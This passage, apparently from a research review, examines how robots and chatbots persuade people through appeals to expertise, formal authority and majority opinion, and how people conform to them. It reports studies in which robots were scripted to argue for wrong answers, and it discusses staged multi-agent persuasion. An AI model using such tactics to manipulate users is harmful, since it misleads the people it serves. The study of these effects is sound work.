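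Langedijk and Fischer report that citing research and appealing to the workers' own expertise both influenced how much people drank, but only the appeal to expertise had significant effects on behaviour. This doesn't establish that the appeal to expertise worked better, because a difference in significance is not a direct comparison of the two strategies.

The strategies are different kinds of argument, even though both mention expertise. "Research shows that drinking water is important" offers testimony from somebody else, which the listener can question in Walton's way: which research, by whom, and did it study people like me? "As a care professional, you know how important it is to drink" offers no outside testimony at all. It reminds listeners of something they already believe and invites them to act on it. (Both sentences are invented examples.)

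The Bayesian account helps to explain why citing research might do little for this audience. A care worker who is already 95 per cent sure that drinking enough water is important would become 99 per cent sure after hearing from an expert with a likelihood ratio of 9, which adds little reason to drink. An appeal to the worker's own knowledge has a likelihood ratio of 1, so any effect it has must come from something other than evidence. It may bring the advice to mind at the right moment. It also compliments the worker and makes refusing slightly awkward, because a professional who tells patients to drink would be ignoring their own advice. John Locke named the *argumentum ad verecundiam* after the shame of contradicting an authority, and in this case the authority is the listener.

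The result may therefore not apply to people without relevant training. A robot can't credibly tell a visitor who knows nothing about viruses that they understand masks as an expert would, and telling a sceptic "you know this already" could irritate them. The experiment also measured compliance rather than a change of opinion, since the care workers presumably already valued drinking water.

Citing research may be even less effective outside the laboratory. The same researchers sent a service robot around a public space to offer people water, with lines such as "Research shows that it is important to drink enough water during the day". Lines that had worked in the laboratory did not necessarily persuade passers-by. The robot's success depended on the setting, on when in the conversation it used the line, and on whether people treated the encounter as social, since people who don't regard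 a robot as a conversation partner have little reason to consider its sources.

The other tests of agents that cite authorities add little evidence. One shopper in the simulated bookshop chose the celebrity's book, and only a handful of people encountered InfoRob's appeals to authority. None of these experiments compared the same advice from an agent citing a relevant expert, an irrelevant celebrity and no source, so they can't show whether listeners respond to expertise or just to a famous name.

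### Labels that make bad arguments look better

Telling people who wrote an argument can affect how carefully they judge it, even without any mention of expertise. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, showed 505 people in the United States 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, with two examples of each of eight types, including appeals to authority and to the majority. People wrote all the comments with help from AI, but the researchers randomly told participants that the author was a human, an AI or one of two combinations of the two, or told them nothing. Participants rated each comment's logical accuracy from 1 to 5.

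| Stated author | Sound comments | Fallacious comments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 |
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 |

The labels made no significant difference to the ratings of sound comments. But people rated fallacious comments almost a full point higher when they thought a human had written them, alone or with AI assistance. They were much worse than people who saw the other labels at telling good arguments from bad ones, but about as confident in their judgements. They also finished in about 25 minutes instead of 28. Nahar and colleagues take this as a sign that a reassuring label led people to read less carefully.

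The AI label is the most relevant one for robots. People who saw it judged fallacious comments about as harshly as people who saw no label. But if a robot attributes its advice to a person, such as a nurse, listeners might miss a flaw in the argument that they would otherwise have noticed. The experiment used written comments from strangers, though, and participants had just read an introduction to fallacies, so they were probably more alert than a patient chatting to a robot.

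Participants in Nahar and colleagues' study rated appeals to authority lower than false dilemmas and appeals to nature, such as arguing that something is good for you because it is natural. So people don't find "an expert says so" especially hard to see through when it stands alone. The paper doesn't break this result down by label, so we can't tell whether thinking that a human wrote the comment made appeals to authority in particular more acceptable.

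A high rating for one of these appeals also may not be a mistake. The study defines the fallacy as insisting that a claim is true because a genuine expert said so, with no other evidence. Its example is that evolution is true because Richard Dawkins, an evolutionary biologist, says it is. This argument doesn't prove its conclusion, but on the Bayesian account an evolutionary biologist's word is good evidence about evolution, so a participant could defend rating the argument 4 out of 5. The ratings also don't measure agreement with the conclusion.

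## Presenting the robot itself as an authority

The waiting-room robot could claim authority for itself instead of citing the WHO. It could say "Infection specialists trained me, and masks reduce the spread of the virus", or "I'm in charge of this waiting room, so please put on a mask."

The robot's expertise is a reason to believe it, since what it says about masks is more likely to be true if specialists trained it. A visitor may also obey the robot because of its formal power, putting on a mask because it runs the waiting room or can send people home, without believing anything new about masks. That power isn't evidence that masks work, since the robot would have it even if they didn't.

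People also challenge expert claims and orders in different ways. Walton's critical questions test what an expert knows. Someone who receives an order from a robot is more likely to ask who put it in charge, whether its authority covers masks and what happens if they refuse.

| Method | Example | What it conveys |
|---|---|---|
| Self-description | "Physiotherapists programmed me" | Expertise |
| Expert speech | Fluent, well-organised descriptions with plenty of facts | Expertise |
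| Role | The robot runs the session | Formal power |
| Command | "Put on a mask" instead of "I think a mask would help" | Formal power |
| Control over rewards | The robot pays for right answers or deducts money for wrong ones | Formal power |

Many jobs combine expertise and power. Patients believe what a nurse says about a drug and also obey a nurse who tells them to stay in bed, so patients who do what a robot nurse says could be responding to its expertise or its power. Torrey's research, cited in *Rhetorical Robots* (Andrist, Spannan and Mutlu, 2013), found that direct commands generally gave people a poor impression of a helpful robot, and that words like "I think" and "maybe" softened the commands.

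### A robot in charge of the experiment

Saunderson and Nejat (2021), in *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, used the robot Pepper to test two kinds of formal power. They define formal authority as power that comes from a role, such as boss or teacher, and real authority as power that comes from control over rewards and penalties.

Half of the 32 participants met Pepper as a peer. Saunderson ran their session in person, introduced Pepper as a helper and asked for its opinion during the tasks. For the other half, Pepper was the experimenter. They knocked, heard Pepper invite them in and found no human in the room. Saunderson watched through a camera and says in Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* that most of them looked uncomfortable for the first 30 seconds to two minutes.

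The tasks tested attention and memory. In one, participants listened to a list of directions and worked out where on a grid they ended up. They gave an answer, heard Pepper's suggestion and gave a final answer, and the researchers measured how much the suggestion changed their answer. Recordings in Hopkin's *To Better Persuade a Human, a Robot Should Use This Trick* show that Pepper's wording was mild in both roles. As the peer, it says "I actually think that we're in row 7 and column 1", and as the experimenter, it says "Personally I counted seven police stations" before asking for a final guess. Pepper didn't order anyone to accept its answer, so the comparison tests the effect of its role, not of commands.

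Participants could also win or lose money. According to University of Toronto Engineering's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive*, each participant did three tasks with Pepper offering rewards for correct answers, then three with Pepper imposing penalties for wrong ones. Cosmos' *Beware the robot bearing gifts* adds that participants started with $10 and that Pepper's suggestion was always correct, so people who ignored it gave up money.

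Pepper was more persuasive as a peer than as the experimenter, and more persuasive with rewards than with penalties. Popular Science reports that the peer had a persuasiveness of around 60 per cent for both men and women. As the experimenter, Pepper persuaded around 45 per cent of women and 25 per cent of men. With only 16 people in each role, the evidence for a difference between men and women is weak.

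Putting the robot in charge made it less persuasive than a peer. Most people who met Pepper as the experimenter had still changed answers to match its hints by the end, and everyone finished the study. This fits the lower percentages if most people accepted some suggestions and refused others.

Saunderson and Nejat suggest that people didn't accept the robot as a legitimate authority, found it dominant or felt that it threatened their autonomy. Another possible explanation is that a human experimenter who asks a robot what it thinks treats its opinion as worth hearing, and nobody did this for Pepper when it was alone with the participant. The groups differed in whether an experimenter was present as well as in Pepper's role, and either difference could have caused the result.

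The advantage of rewards is similarly uncertain. Saunderson and Nejat explain it using prospect theory, which says that people avoid risk when they stand to gain, so they should take the robot's suggestion if it seems safer than their own guess. On this explanation, participants respected Pepper's knowledge even while they disliked its power. But if rewards came first for everyone, people may have relied on Pepper less in the penalty round just because they had more practice.

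Robots in charge of a task have had more success when they ask people to do work. *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots* (Chang, Rea and colleagues, 2025) reviews several such experiments. A robot experimenter kept people labelling data, a tedious job, even after they complained. An android that resembled a famous professor got people to shred documents. These robots got their authority from humans, because a researcher had introduced them as experimenters or participants knew of the professor. Their requests also differed from Pepper's suggestions, because being in charge of an experiment gives participants a good reason to keep working but doesn't make a robot more accurate at a task like counting police stations.

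Chang and colleagues tried to create authority through behaviour alone. They showed 942 people in Taiwan videos in which Pepper, as a museum guide, made four requests, such as a donation of 1,000 yen. In one version Pepper conversed more freely, varied its reply times and speed, and detected things without looking at them. Viewers of that version agreed to an average of 3.53 requests, compared with 3.42 for a stiffer version (p = 0.047), but they sensed less authority in the robot. Several praised the conversation, so they may have agreed because they liked the robot. All the viewers were also answering on behalf of an actor in the video, and the donation cost them nothing.

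### A robot that says it is an expert

Winkle, Lemaignan and colleagues (2019), in *Effective Persuasion Strategies for Socially Assistive Robots*, had Pepper ask people to do a wrist exercise for tennis elbow. Participants could stop whenever they liked, and Pepper ended the session after 30 turns of the wrist. Before the exercise, it talked to each person in one of four ways:

| Script | What Pepper talked about | People | Average turns |
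|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Its height and weight, local transport and the weather | 22 | 15.1 |
| Expertise | The physiotherapists who programmed it, and facts about tennis elbow | 20 | 19.5 |
| Goodwill | The person's feelings, with a sympathetic reply | 28 | 24.9 |
| Similarity | The person's exercise preferences, which it claimed to share | 20 | 25.3 |

Compared with the control script, goodwill and similarity each added about ten turns, and both differences were significant. Expertise added 4.4 turns, which was not significant (p = 0.345), but by a rough calculation the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −1 to 10 turns, so expertise could have had no effect or one as large as goodwill's. Only the expertise script included information about what the exercise was designed to treat, and Winkle and colleagues acknowledge that this reference to the exercise could also have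 influenced people.

Participants may already have seen Pepper as an expert, since they rated its expertise at 4.0 out of 5 while it was still in sleep mode. Expertise was also of little relevance to the task. Everyone had healthy wrists, so the robot's knowledge of tennis elbow gave them no reason to do more turns. A robot that had asked about their feelings may have given them a reason, if stopping early felt like letting it down.

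The questionnaires did not show these effects. People's ratings of Pepper's expertise, trustworthiness, goodwill, sociability and likeability did not differ significantly between the scripts, and none of them correlated significantly with the number of turns. Winkle and colleagues suspect that questions written for human speakers work badly for robots. Answers to the different goodwill questions were barely related to one another, and one participant found it hard to say whether a machine was honest. Another treated the robot as a messenger for its makers, thinking that its kindness was genuine because the people who programmed it had meant well.

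An earlier experiment by Saunderson had a similar result, according to Popular Science. A robot was more persuasive when it said it would be happy or sad about a person's choice than when it said "I can count perfectly, so this is the answer". The emotional statements swayed people even though they knew the robot had no feelings.

### A robot that sounds like an expert

Andrist and colleagues separated what a robot knows from how well it speaks. Two small Lego robots described rival sights in a fictional city, and 48 people chose which to visit from ten pairs. A robot with high practical knowledge gave four facts about each sight, and one with low knowledge gave two. A robot with high rhetorical skill used three of five devices: concern for the listener, references to past experience, good organisation, metaphors and fluent speech. For a cathedral, the four scripts looked like this:

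| | Two facts | Four facts |
|---|---|---|
| **Low rhetorical skill** | Visible from anywhere, with high towers | The same, plus spiral stairways with over 350 steps |
| **High rhetorical skill** | Visible from anywhere, with towers "as tall as the clouds on some days" | The same metaphor, plus the stairways and steps |

Participants chose sights described with four facts 66 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for those described with two. They chose sights with skilled descriptions 57 per cent of the time, against 43 per cent for those without. They favoured skilled descriptions whether the robot gave two facts or four.

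The extra facts probably did not work by making the robot seem knowledgeable. A spiral stairway is a reason to visit a cathedral no matter who mentions it, so a robot that leaves it out makes a weaker case. The unskilled robots also paused for a second and a half between sentences, so part of the advantage of skilled speech may have come from the awkwardness of those pauses.

One of the devices turns an appeal to popularity into a claim of expertise. The unskilled line is "A lot of visitors go to this museum each year", and the skilled one begins "I send a lot of visitors". Both mention the many visitors, but the skilled line also claims work experience that the robot doesn't have.

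Skilled speech made people rate the robots as more competent, persuasive and sociable, but not more trustworthy. Extra facts raised trust as well. Andrist and colleagues warn against using expert language without the knowledge to support it, for example to recommend a prescription drug. The value of eloquence may also depend on the audience. In *Effects of Culture on the Credibility of Robot Speech*, an experiment with 96 people, rhetorical devices mattered more to the credibility of Arabic-speaking robots in Lebanon than of English-speaking robots in the United States.

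### Students who knew the right answer

In two experiments at Swedish schools, students gave up correct answers after a robot argued for wrong ones. The robot was Furhat, a mechanical head with an animated face projected onto a mask.

In *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2026) had 22 students from one technical class solve a geometry problem with Furhat. The last step used a theorem the students had recently learned: an angle at the centre of a circle is twice the angle at the edge that stands on the same arc. The angle at the edge, a, was 32 degrees, so the angle at the centre, Y, was 64. Every student showed some knowledge of the theorem during the session by naming it, stating that Y is twice a, or doing the calculation. Furhat maintained that Y was four times a, or 128 degrees.

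Its most elaborate argument started from a true premise. The diagram included another angle, b, which was equal to a. Furhat claimed that Y was twice the sum of a and b:

> 2 × (32 + 32) = 128

The argument is confusing because it sounds like the theorem, but the theorem doubles one angle, not the sum of two. The students did not know that one of the two experimenters in the room was choosing Furhat's lines from a fixed list. The researchers presented Furhat as a fellow problem-solver and deliberately gave it no claims to expertise.

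Three students gave way as soon as Furhat disagreed, and another 11 gave way during the debate that followed. Eight held out. The researchers compared the 19 who debated:

| | Gave way (11) | Held out (8) |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion of their own maths ability (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Use of conversational AI (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| Preference for human-like robots (0 to 1) | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Time spent looking at the problem before the disagreement | 81% | 92% |
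| Delay before replying to the disagreement | 2.2 seconds | 3.7 seconds |

These differences are large, but they come from 19 students, nearly all of them male, and the researchers treat them as hypotheses. The study measured AI use with a single question. Students who thought they were good at maths may also have been good at it, so skill rather than confidence may have protected them.

Some students gave way without believing Furhat. Agreeing ended the argument, while resisting usually brought another challenge. Straight after the session, students who gave way trusted Furhat's mathematics more and those who held out trusted it less. The gap had narrowed about ten minutes later, before anyone told them that Furhat was wrong. The study had no control group, so a classmate or a printed solution might have had the same effect.

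*Sense and Sensibility* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2025) is the team's follow-up, although it came out first. Forty students judged eight true-or-false statements about electric circuits. They answered, heard Furhat's answer and four arguments for it, then answered again. Furhat was right about six statements and wrong about the two easiest.

Students disagreed with Furhat 139 times and switched to its answer 117 times. They switched in 83 of 94 disagreements when Furhat was right (88 per cent) and in 34 of 45 when it was wrong (76 per cent). The difference was not significant. Wrong answers about the two easiest statements rose from 35 out of 80 before Furhat's arguments to 69 out of 80 afterwards. Students' ability, estimated mostly from a test taken a month earlier, did not predict who switched.

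Students with above-average experience of language models were 71 per cent more likely to follow Furhat when it was wrong (p = 0.038). The researchers tested about two dozen questionnaire items, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. But they had predicted this result from the geometry experiment, which makes it more credible. It doesn't show that using AI makes people credulous, because students who already trust technology may use AI more.

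Furhat also varied how certain it sounded on four of the questions it got right. Students followed it in 94 per cent of disagreements (17 of 18) when it sounded certain ("I'm convinced that it's true"), 83 per cent (19 of 23) when it sounded neutral and 71 per cent (10 of 14) when it sounded uncertain ("I might be wrong"). The researchers' statistical model showed a clear difference between certain and uncertain (p = 0.001), but Fisher's exact test, a simple test on the counts, gives p = 0.14. González-Oliveras and colleagues recommend that robots signal doubt when their information is unreliable. This is sensible, but they haven't tested whether it would protect students, because Furhat never sounded uncertain while giving a wrong answer.

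### Believing a robot and obeying it

The school experiments are the best evidence that people defer to a robot because they think it is knowledgeable. Furhat had no power over the students, and they followed its bad arguments almost as often as its good ones. If they had been judging the arguments alone, the difference should have been larger, especially on the easiest questions. Social pressure could instead explain the result, though this is more plausible in the geometry debate than in the circuit experiment, where students entered their final answers on a screen.

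Saunderson and Nejat's experiment is the best evidence that people resist being controlled. It doesn't contradict the school results, because Pepper was most persuasive when, like Furhat, it offered an answer and left the decision to the person. Pepper gave the same kind of help in both roles, so its power is a more obvious explanation than a difference in its apparent knowledge, though the absence of a human is a serious alternative.

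The wrist exercise and the city tour can't separate the two kinds of authority. Pepper directed the exercise in every version, and the number of turns measures willingness to continue, not belief. The Lego robots in the city tour had no power, but the extra facts they gave were themselves reasons to agree. The robot in *Appeals to Expertise Make Robots Persuasive in Human-Robot Healthcare Interaction* appealed to care workers' own expertise, so the study doesn't show whether a robot persuades people by claiming expertise for itself.

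An experiment could separate belief from obedience by varying the robot's expertise and power independently. Each participant would meet a robot that either had relevant training or lacked it, and that either ran the session or assisted. A human would introduce every robot in the same words and then leave. The robot would give an opinion on a factual question and, separately, ask for a tedious favour. If expertise works by changing beliefs, it should mainly affect the factual answers. If people accept the robot's power, they should do more of the favour when it is in charge. If they resent that power, they may refuse the favour and also reject factual answers they would have accepted from an assisting robot.

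## Appealing to what most people think or do

A robot with no expertise or power of its own can still appeal to what other people think or do. The waiting-room robot could say, "Most of our visitors wear a mask." The clinic could also show the visitor a majority by having three robots at the door say, one after another, to wear a mask.

A visitor who hears a stated majority has to trust the robot's claim, because the people it describes aren't present. The visitor can see and hear a displayed majority, but can't tell whether the robots produced their answers separately or a programmer gave all three the same line. Most of the large studies of people used stated majorities, while nearly all the robot experiments used displayed ones, so results from one set of studies don't transfer easily to the other.

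### Using others as information, or fitting in with them

People follow a majority for two main reasons, which the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished in 1955. In informational conformity, people treat other people's answers as evidence about the right answer. In normative conformity, they go along with the group to be accepted or to avoid embarrassment, and may privately think the group is wrong. For example, a visitor to a clinic where the other patients are wearing masks might put one on because those patients may have heard about an outbreak (informational) or because people are staring (normative).

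*Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) describes the classic experiment on conformity, Solomon Asch's line-judging test of 1951. Each participant sat with a group of actors and said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the actors all gave the same wrong answer. Participants went along with them in 32 per cent of those rounds, although a quarter of participants never did.

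The right answer was obvious, so Asch's participants had little need to learn it from others. Later versions of the test support the idea that many agreed with the group to fit in, because people tend to resist the group when they can write their answers down privately. Conformity also increases when the lines are more similar in length, which makes other people's answers more useful as evidence. It drops sharply if just one actor disagrees with the others, even by giving a different wrong answer.

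### When a majority is evidence

Suppose each robot's opinion is weak evidence that masks work, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and the visitor starts with a belief of 30 per cent, or odds of about 0.43. If the three robots formed their opinions independently, the visitor should multiply the odds by 1.5 three times. If two of them merely copied the first, only one opinion counts:

> three independent opinions: 0.43 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 1.45, or 59 per cent
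> one opinion and two copies: 0.43 × 1.5 ≈ 0.64, or 39 per cent

A visitor seldom knows which of these is true. Suppose a robot would favour masks 60 per cent of the time if they work and 40 per cent of the time if they don't, and let c be the probability that two of the robots are copies. When all three favour masks, the likelihood ratio is:

> (0.6 × c + 0.6³ × (1 − c)) / (0.4 × c + 0.4³ × (1 − c))

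| Chance that two robots are copies (c) | Likelihood ratio | Belief after all three agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.4 | 59% |
| 10% | 2.6 | 53% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 43% |
| 100% | 1.5 | 39% |

Even a slight suspicion of copying removes much of the benefit, because unanimity is a sign that the robots may be copies. Copies always agree, whereas if masks work, three independent robots of this quality would all favour them only 22 per cent of the time.

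Three robots that run the same program on the same information do not give independent opinions, even if nobody told them to agree. If they use the same language model, each may word its advice differently, but they will tend to make the same mistakes because they learned from the same training data. Asking one model three times mainly shows how consistent it is. Using three different models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Robots with identical software can still be independent on some questions, such as the length of a line, where their measurement errors may differ if each robot views the line from a different angle with its own camera.

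The same arithmetic gives an exchange rate between popular and expert opinion. Jos Hornikx, Adam Harris and Jorrig Boekema asked in 2018 how many laypeople it takes to counter one expert. If the expert has a likelihood ratio of 9 and each layperson has a ratio of 1.5, the number is:

> ln(9) / ln(1.5) ≈ 5.4

Six independent laypeople would therefore outweigh the expert. If each layperson's ratio were only 1.1, it would take 24. Hornikx and colleagues calculated such numbers for several situations, asked people for their own estimates, and found that people took the relevant factors into account. This suggests people don't automatically treat a majority as better or worse than an expert.

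### Stated majorities

In the best-known experiment with a stated majority, in 2008, Noah Goldstein, Robert Cialdini and Vladas Griskevicius compared two cards in hotel bathrooms. One asked guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the environment, and the other said that most guests reused theirs. About 35 per cent of guests reused their towels with the environmental card and 44 per cent with the majority card. In a second experiment, the most successful card said that most guests who had stayed in the same room had reused their towels. With that card, 49 per cent of guests reused theirs, against 37 per cent with the environmental card. Earlier occupants of a room can't know more about towels than other guests do, so the added effect of mentioning the room is hard to explain as guests following better-informed people.

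Much larger studies have found smaller effects. Hunt Allcott's 2011 analysis of about 600,000 American households found that letters comparing a household's energy use with its neighbours' reduced consumption by 2 per cent on average. The letters also gave tips on saving energy, which may have caused some of the reduction.

The study closest to a health robot's task is a survey experiment with 484,239 people in 23 countries, which Alex Moehring and colleagues published in 2023. They told some participants, accurately, how many people in their country would accept a COVID-19 vaccine. This raised participants' intention to be vaccinated by a few hundredths of a point on a five-point scale, mainly among the undecided. The evidence was mixed on whether similar information affected their intention to wear masks.

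In an experiment on about 61 million Facebook users during the 2010 US elections, Robert Bond and colleagues compared the influence of an anonymous majority with that of friends. One message included a running count of users who said they had voted. People who saw it voted at the same rate as people who saw no message. Another version added photographs of up to six friends who had voted, and raised turnout by about 0.4 percentage points.

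These results suggest roughly how much a robot could achieve by mentioning a majority. If ratings have a standard deviation of one point, reliably detecting a change of 0.04 points takes about 10,000 people in each group. A laboratory study would need far fewer people to detect an effect as large as the one in the hotel, but still several hundred per group.

Robot experiments have involved far fewer people. InfoRob's appeal to popularity seemed to lower agreement, but at most a handful of people heard it. The two Lego tour guides mentioned a museum's many visitors in both their plain and their eloquent scripts, so that experiment had no condition without an appeal to popularity. It is hard to find controlled tests in which a robot or chatbot gives the same advice with and without an honest statement about what most people do.

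The written arguments that Ervas and colleagues used are closer to a robot's script, though their majority was a group of friends. All 24 arguments began with the words "Friends say", as in "Friends say that girl is a gem", followed by the conclusion that people will admire her wherever she goes. After each one, 62 Italian speakers rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with the conclusion and how much they would feel part of this group of friends:

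| Wording of the friends' opinion | Feeling part of the group | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, plain ("beautiful") | 3.17 | 3.42 |
| Positive, familiar metaphor ("a gem") | 3.13 | 3.39 |
| Positive, novel metaphor ("a sparkle") | 2.85 | 2.88 |
| Negative, plain ("lazy") | 2.49 | 2.92 |
| Negative, familiar metaphor ("an amoeba") | 2.38 | 2.70 |
| Negative, novel metaphor ("an octopus") | 2.22 | 2.19 |

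The familiar metaphors did no better than plain words, so people probably felt closer to the friends because the opinion was kind. The two ratings rise and fall almost together, which fits the idea that people agree with groups they would like to belong to, but they may equally have felt part of a group because they agreed with it. Every argument cited the friends, so the experiment can't show how much citing them increased agreement.

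### Robots in the line test

Jürgen Brandstetter and colleagues recreated Asch's test with robots in *A peer pressure experiment* (2014). According to Vollmer and colleagues, Brandstetter's team used four Naos, humanoid robots just over half a metre tall, dressed them in different outfits and gave them recorded human voices. Adults conformed to human peers but not to the robots, whether the lines were easy or hard to tell apart. Beckner, Racz and colleagues found the same contrast in *Participants conform to humans but not to humanoid robots* (2016), where they asked people to form the past tense of English verbs.

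Vollmer and colleagues then ran the line test with 60 adults. Twenty answered alone, 20 with three human actors and 20 with three small humanoid robots. The actors reduced the odds of a correct answer in the critical rounds by about 80 per cent. In those sessions, 83 per cent of the participants' mistakes matched the actors' answer. Each round had two wrong lines, so random mistakes would have matched about half the time.

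The robots had no significant effect on the adults (p = 0.48). By a rough calculation, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 37 per cent fall in the odds of a correct answer to a more than twofold rise. The experiment therefore rules out an effect as large as that of human peers, but not a modest one.

The same three robots did influence children. Vollmer and colleagues tested 43 primary school pupils aged seven to nine, about half alone and half with the robots. The University of Plymouth, where some of the researchers worked, reported that the children scored 87 per cent alone and 75 per cent with the robots. Of the mistakes children made with the robots, 74 per cent matched the robots' answer. The children's accuracy didn't fall in rounds where the robots answered correctly, so the novelty of sitting with robots can't explain the result.

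It is less certain that the children were responding to a group. An adult experimenter had set up the robots, and Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge that the children may have thought the robots had the adult's authority. A single robot might have had the same effect. The researchers also couldn't say whether robots influence children as much as other children do. They didn't test children with human peers because getting several children to act convincingly is difficult.

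### Questions without an obvious answer

Adults do follow robots when the right answer is less clear. Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues (2018), in *Humans Conform to Robots*, had 30 people play a game with no objectively correct answers alongside three robots. Participants gave a preliminary answer and then a final one. Those who saw the robots' preliminary answers in between changed theirs to match 29 per cent of the time. In a control group that didn't see the robots' answers, 6 per cent of answers changed to match by coincidence.

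The control group makes this a better test of influence than counting changed answers alone. Participants at first conformed at about the same rate as Asch's, but many stopped after the robots chose an answer that turned out to be wrong. That is a reasonable response because the three robots always agreed, so if one was wrong, they all were.

A later experiment with 63 people tried to separate the reasons for conforming. In *A Minority of One against a Majority of Robots*, Salomons, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues varied how much participants knew about the robots' answers and whether they knew they were in the minority. Both kinds of knowledge increased conformity. People who knew they were outnumbered also reported more pressure to change their answers, so the researchers concluded that robots can cause normative as well as informational conformity. But being outnumbered is also evidence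 that you may be wrong, so the two kinds of conformity are hard to separate.

Two robots can be enough. Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues (2025), in *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?*, sat 17 students and researchers between two Furhats and asked them which of two words better described a set of pictures. A survey had established beforehand that both words fitted reasonably well. Participants chose a word, heard each robot's choice and could then change their own:

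| Who disagreed with the participant | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Both robots | 15 of 66 |
| One robot (either one) | 4 of 204 |
| Neither robot | 0 of 87 |

(The counts follow from the published percentages.)

The experiment does not show how much a second robot adds, because when only one robot disagreed, the other had just sided with the participant, giving them an ally. Testing this would require a version with only one robot in the room. Participants also took longer to give their final answers when both robots disagreed with them, including when they kept their original choice. Pusceddu and colleagues suggest that a pair of robots could use this hesitation to make people think twice about a suspected scam.

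Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, did test a single adviser as well as groups. They had Japanese adults predict whether people in old American datasets earned more than $50,000, would reoffend within two years or would want to meet a speed-dating partner again. Each participant worked through 50 cases of one kind. For each case, they made a prediction, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and then made a final prediction. The advisers were simple prediction programs that were each right in exactly 70 per cent of cases, and a language model put their reasons into words.

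The table gives the share of cases in which people switched to the majority's answer after first disagreeing with it:

| Prediction | One AI | Three AIs, two against one | Three AIs, all agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54% | 44% | 84% |
| Reoffending | 33% | 28% | 56% |
| Dating | 43% | 35% | 63% |

This pattern is close to the Bayesian result. An adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 / 0.3, or 2.3. In a two-to-one split, the dissenter cancels one member of the majority, which leaves the evidence of a single adviser. People gave the majority's advice slightly less weight than that. Three independent advisers who agree have a combined ratio of 12.7, so people had good reason to switch more often when all three agreed.

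But the advisers had all learned from the same 500 cases, so they weren't independent. If they had been, and if their mistakes had also been unrelated to the participants', a unanimous panel that contradicted someone would have been right about 88 per cent of the time. People predicting income switched in 84 per cent of such cases, so about 76 per cent of their final answers would then have been correct. Only 57 per cent were, probably because some cases misled both people and programs. When all three AIs were wrong about someone's income, participants kept only 21 per cent of their correct first answers, compared with 60 per cent when the panel split.

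Most participants didn't feel pushed by the AIs, and average pressure ratings were between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, whatever the size of the panel. A few described something more like fitting in, including one who wrote "I felt I had to go along" with the majority. The experimenters let agreement between the AIs arise naturally instead of assigning it at random, so the AIs may have agreed more often on clearer cases. People may have switched partly because those cases were clearer.

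Three AIs made people more accurate than one on the income task (about 74 against 71 per cent) and the dating task (68 against 64 per cent). Five brought no further benefit and were not significantly better than one on any task. When five AIs split three to two, people's accuracy did not improve after they read the advice.

### Agents that persuade together

The robots in the line test gave answers without arguing for them. A designer who wants to change someone's mind could instead have several agents argue for a position. In experiments with people by Stephen Harkins and Richard Petty in 1981, three strong arguments were more persuasive when three speakers gave one each than when one speaker gave all three. When the arguments were weak, three speakers were less persuasive than one. Additional speakers seem to make listeners think harder about the arguments, which helps persuade them only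 if the arguments are strong.

In *Is Two Better than One?*, Kantharaju, De Franco and colleagues (2018) tested this idea with animated characters who recommended imaginary films. The 209 participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to watch each film, then watched a clip promoting the one they had rated lowest. Every clip contained six arguments, so adding a second character didn't add reasons. Either one character gave all six, two characters split them, or one character addressed them to another, who seemed to be gradually persuaded as the user watched.

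| Setting | Average rise in rating | How persuasive users found it (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| One character addresses the user | 0.29 | 2.88 |
| Two characters address the user | 0.41 | 3.03 |
| One character persuades the other | 0.60 | 2.97 |

Kantharaju and colleagues report no significant differences between settings in how much users' ratings changed, though they call it "quite evident" that two characters work better than one. Ratings would probably have risen somewhat in every setting anyway, because low first ratings tend to go up. Users gave the highest persuasiveness scores to the characters who spoke to them directly, but their ratings rose most when they watched one character persuade the other. Neither ranking is reliable with about 70 people in each setting.

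A study with physical robots suggests the opposite. *Impact of robot size and number on human-robot persuasion* (2024) reports that its 73 participants were more receptive to a single robot than to a group, and that Nao was more persuasive than Pepper. With that many participants, even a comparison of two equal groups could reliably detect only differences of about two-thirds of a standard deviation or more. The kind of choice may also matter. In an earlier experiment by the same group, *Effect of number of robots on perceived persuasion and competence*, one or two robots talked to people who were choosing between two drinks. A second robot's opinion adds pressure but almost no evidence about which drink a person will enjoy.

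Robots can also reach a consensus in front of the user, which Sakai, Mitsuda and colleagues (2024) studied in *Effects of Demonstrating Consensus Between Robots to Change User's Opinion*. According to a summary by Sasaki and Inaba (2025) in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, people stated an opinion and then watched two robots come to an agreement, which influenced their confidence in that opinion. This is a weaker result than persuasion, because confidence can fall without the opinion changing.

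*Investigation of Effects of Discussion Development and Appearance on User's Understanding* analysed 2,925 conversations at a month-long exhibition. Visitors became more confident in their opinion when a small humanoid robot that shared it disagreed with a robot that didn't. Robots that closely resembled humans did not have this effect. A debate between robots staged to win over a sceptic could therefore strengthen the sceptic's view.

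Sasaki and Inaba ran the most informative experiment of this kind because it was large and included a version with no second agent. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 tried to persuade 480 people in Japan to eat more regular or better-balanced meals. For three-quarters of them, a second chatbot called Yuu joined the conversation, and the first chatbot tried to persuade it too. Yuu started out doubtful and either said in the third of five turns that it was convinced or stayed doubtful to the end. Some participants first had a friendly chat with Yuu about sleep, exercise or cleaning.

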